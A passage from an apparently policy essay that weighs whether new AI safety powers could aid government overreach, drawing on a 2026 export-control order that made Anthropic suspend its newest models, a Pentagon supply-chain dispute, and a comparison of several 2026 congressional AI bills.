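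The calculation also assumes that the agency can only make dictatorship more likely. Suppose that without the agency there is a 3% chance that a company's leaders use AI to take over, and that its inspectors would lower this to 2%. Even with the half point of risk it adds, the agency would then reduce the total risk of dictatorship by half a point, and would be worth having whatever the value of *d*. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Legislators can most easily change the checks in the law, which directly affect the one-in-twenty figure.

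### What the government did to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company could comply only by turning the models off for everyone, which it did. An American official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, whose report *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

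The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to have heard of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a product to defend, and outsiders could not check its account because the government had not published its reasons.

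The Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. No AI safety law was involved. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government had not used this tool before and had issued the order after an "obscure, unclear, and debatable" evaluation. The Institute for Law & AI took no position on whether the decision was wise. It objected that officials had improvised with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have been lawful, and that they had given the company no due process.

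So officials relaxed the ordinary limits without any new agency. Safety advocacy may still have been part of the motive. Anthropic had said publicly that such models could help hackers, which was why it had built the safeguards, and an official who believed this had a reason to act quickly. The warnings helped make the order thinkable, but Congress had granted the power long before.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had even less to do with safety powers. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic. Officials had used a power over military purchasing to punish the company for its limits on surveillance. The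 critics were right to fear that a government would use its powers for other purposes, but in this case the company worried about safety was resisting the government.

Both episodes are evidence that a government will stretch its existing powers to put pressure on an AI company. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could use such powers to end democracy. Neither was a power seizure, meaning a lasting takeover without lawful consent. A court stopped one of them, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

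In its statement on the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should have the power to block models, under a law that makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The bills of 2026

On 16 September a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety told the Senate in a letter that advanced AI poses "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Two days earlier President Trump had called warnings like theirs a hoax. The coalition was therefore asking Congress to strengthen an executive that was already hostile to it, so its opponents could control the new powers without first winning an election.

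*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
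| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | The government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The Commerce Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models |
| Notable feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

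The FRONTIER Act leaves officials the least discretion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July version, which Trahan has since revised, would have the government license outside verifiers and let it seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The text of that version, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Because this threshold is far below extinction, officials could act before the worst happens, but they could also invoke the law much more often than talk of human survival would suggest.

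Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though it sounds like the largest grant of power. The executive has kept expanding its power without these laws. For example, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. For someone who fears arbitrary government, a licence with published criteria could be better than a letter that gives no reasons.

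The SAFE AI Act would add the most new powers. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require meaningful human oversight and limit the growth of capabilities. Hashim and colleagues note that this could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. These powers come at least partly from safety advocacy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". The office of Rep. George Whitesides says a narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to the AI employees' July letter.

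The sponsors of SAFE AI promise due process, civil penalties and emergency powers only for a "serious and immediate danger". But the timetable is a weakness, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the department that sent the Fable letter would have a new power to stop models without the government standards and resident evaluators that could show whether an order was justified. Legislators could fix this by making early orders expire quickly unless a judge approves them.

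Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead give the emergency power to the Homeland Security Department. The department could order companies to act against systems that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The president appoints both of these officials and the Homeland Security secretary, so the consultation is a weak check on a president who wants to misuse the power. A judge or an opposition legislator would be a stronger check. Leaving state laws in place, as the December proposals do, guards against weak federal rules but does little to restrain a federal official.

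| Power | Did it exist before the safety campaign? |
|---|---|
| Barring foreign nationals from using a model | Yes, under export controls |
| Labelling a supplier a risk to military systems | Yes, under purchasing rules |
| Approving each advanced model before release | Partly, through the administration's current practice |
| Placing evaluators inside companies and limiting the pace of AI development | No |

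A new licensing law would restrain the government only if it also removed the powers the government already has. If a president can still stop a model with an export-control letter, officials can avoid the new law's hearings and appeals by choosing whichever method has fewer checks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. This is a drawback for someone worried mainly about rogue AI, but someone worried mainly about the White House might see it as a reason to support the bill.
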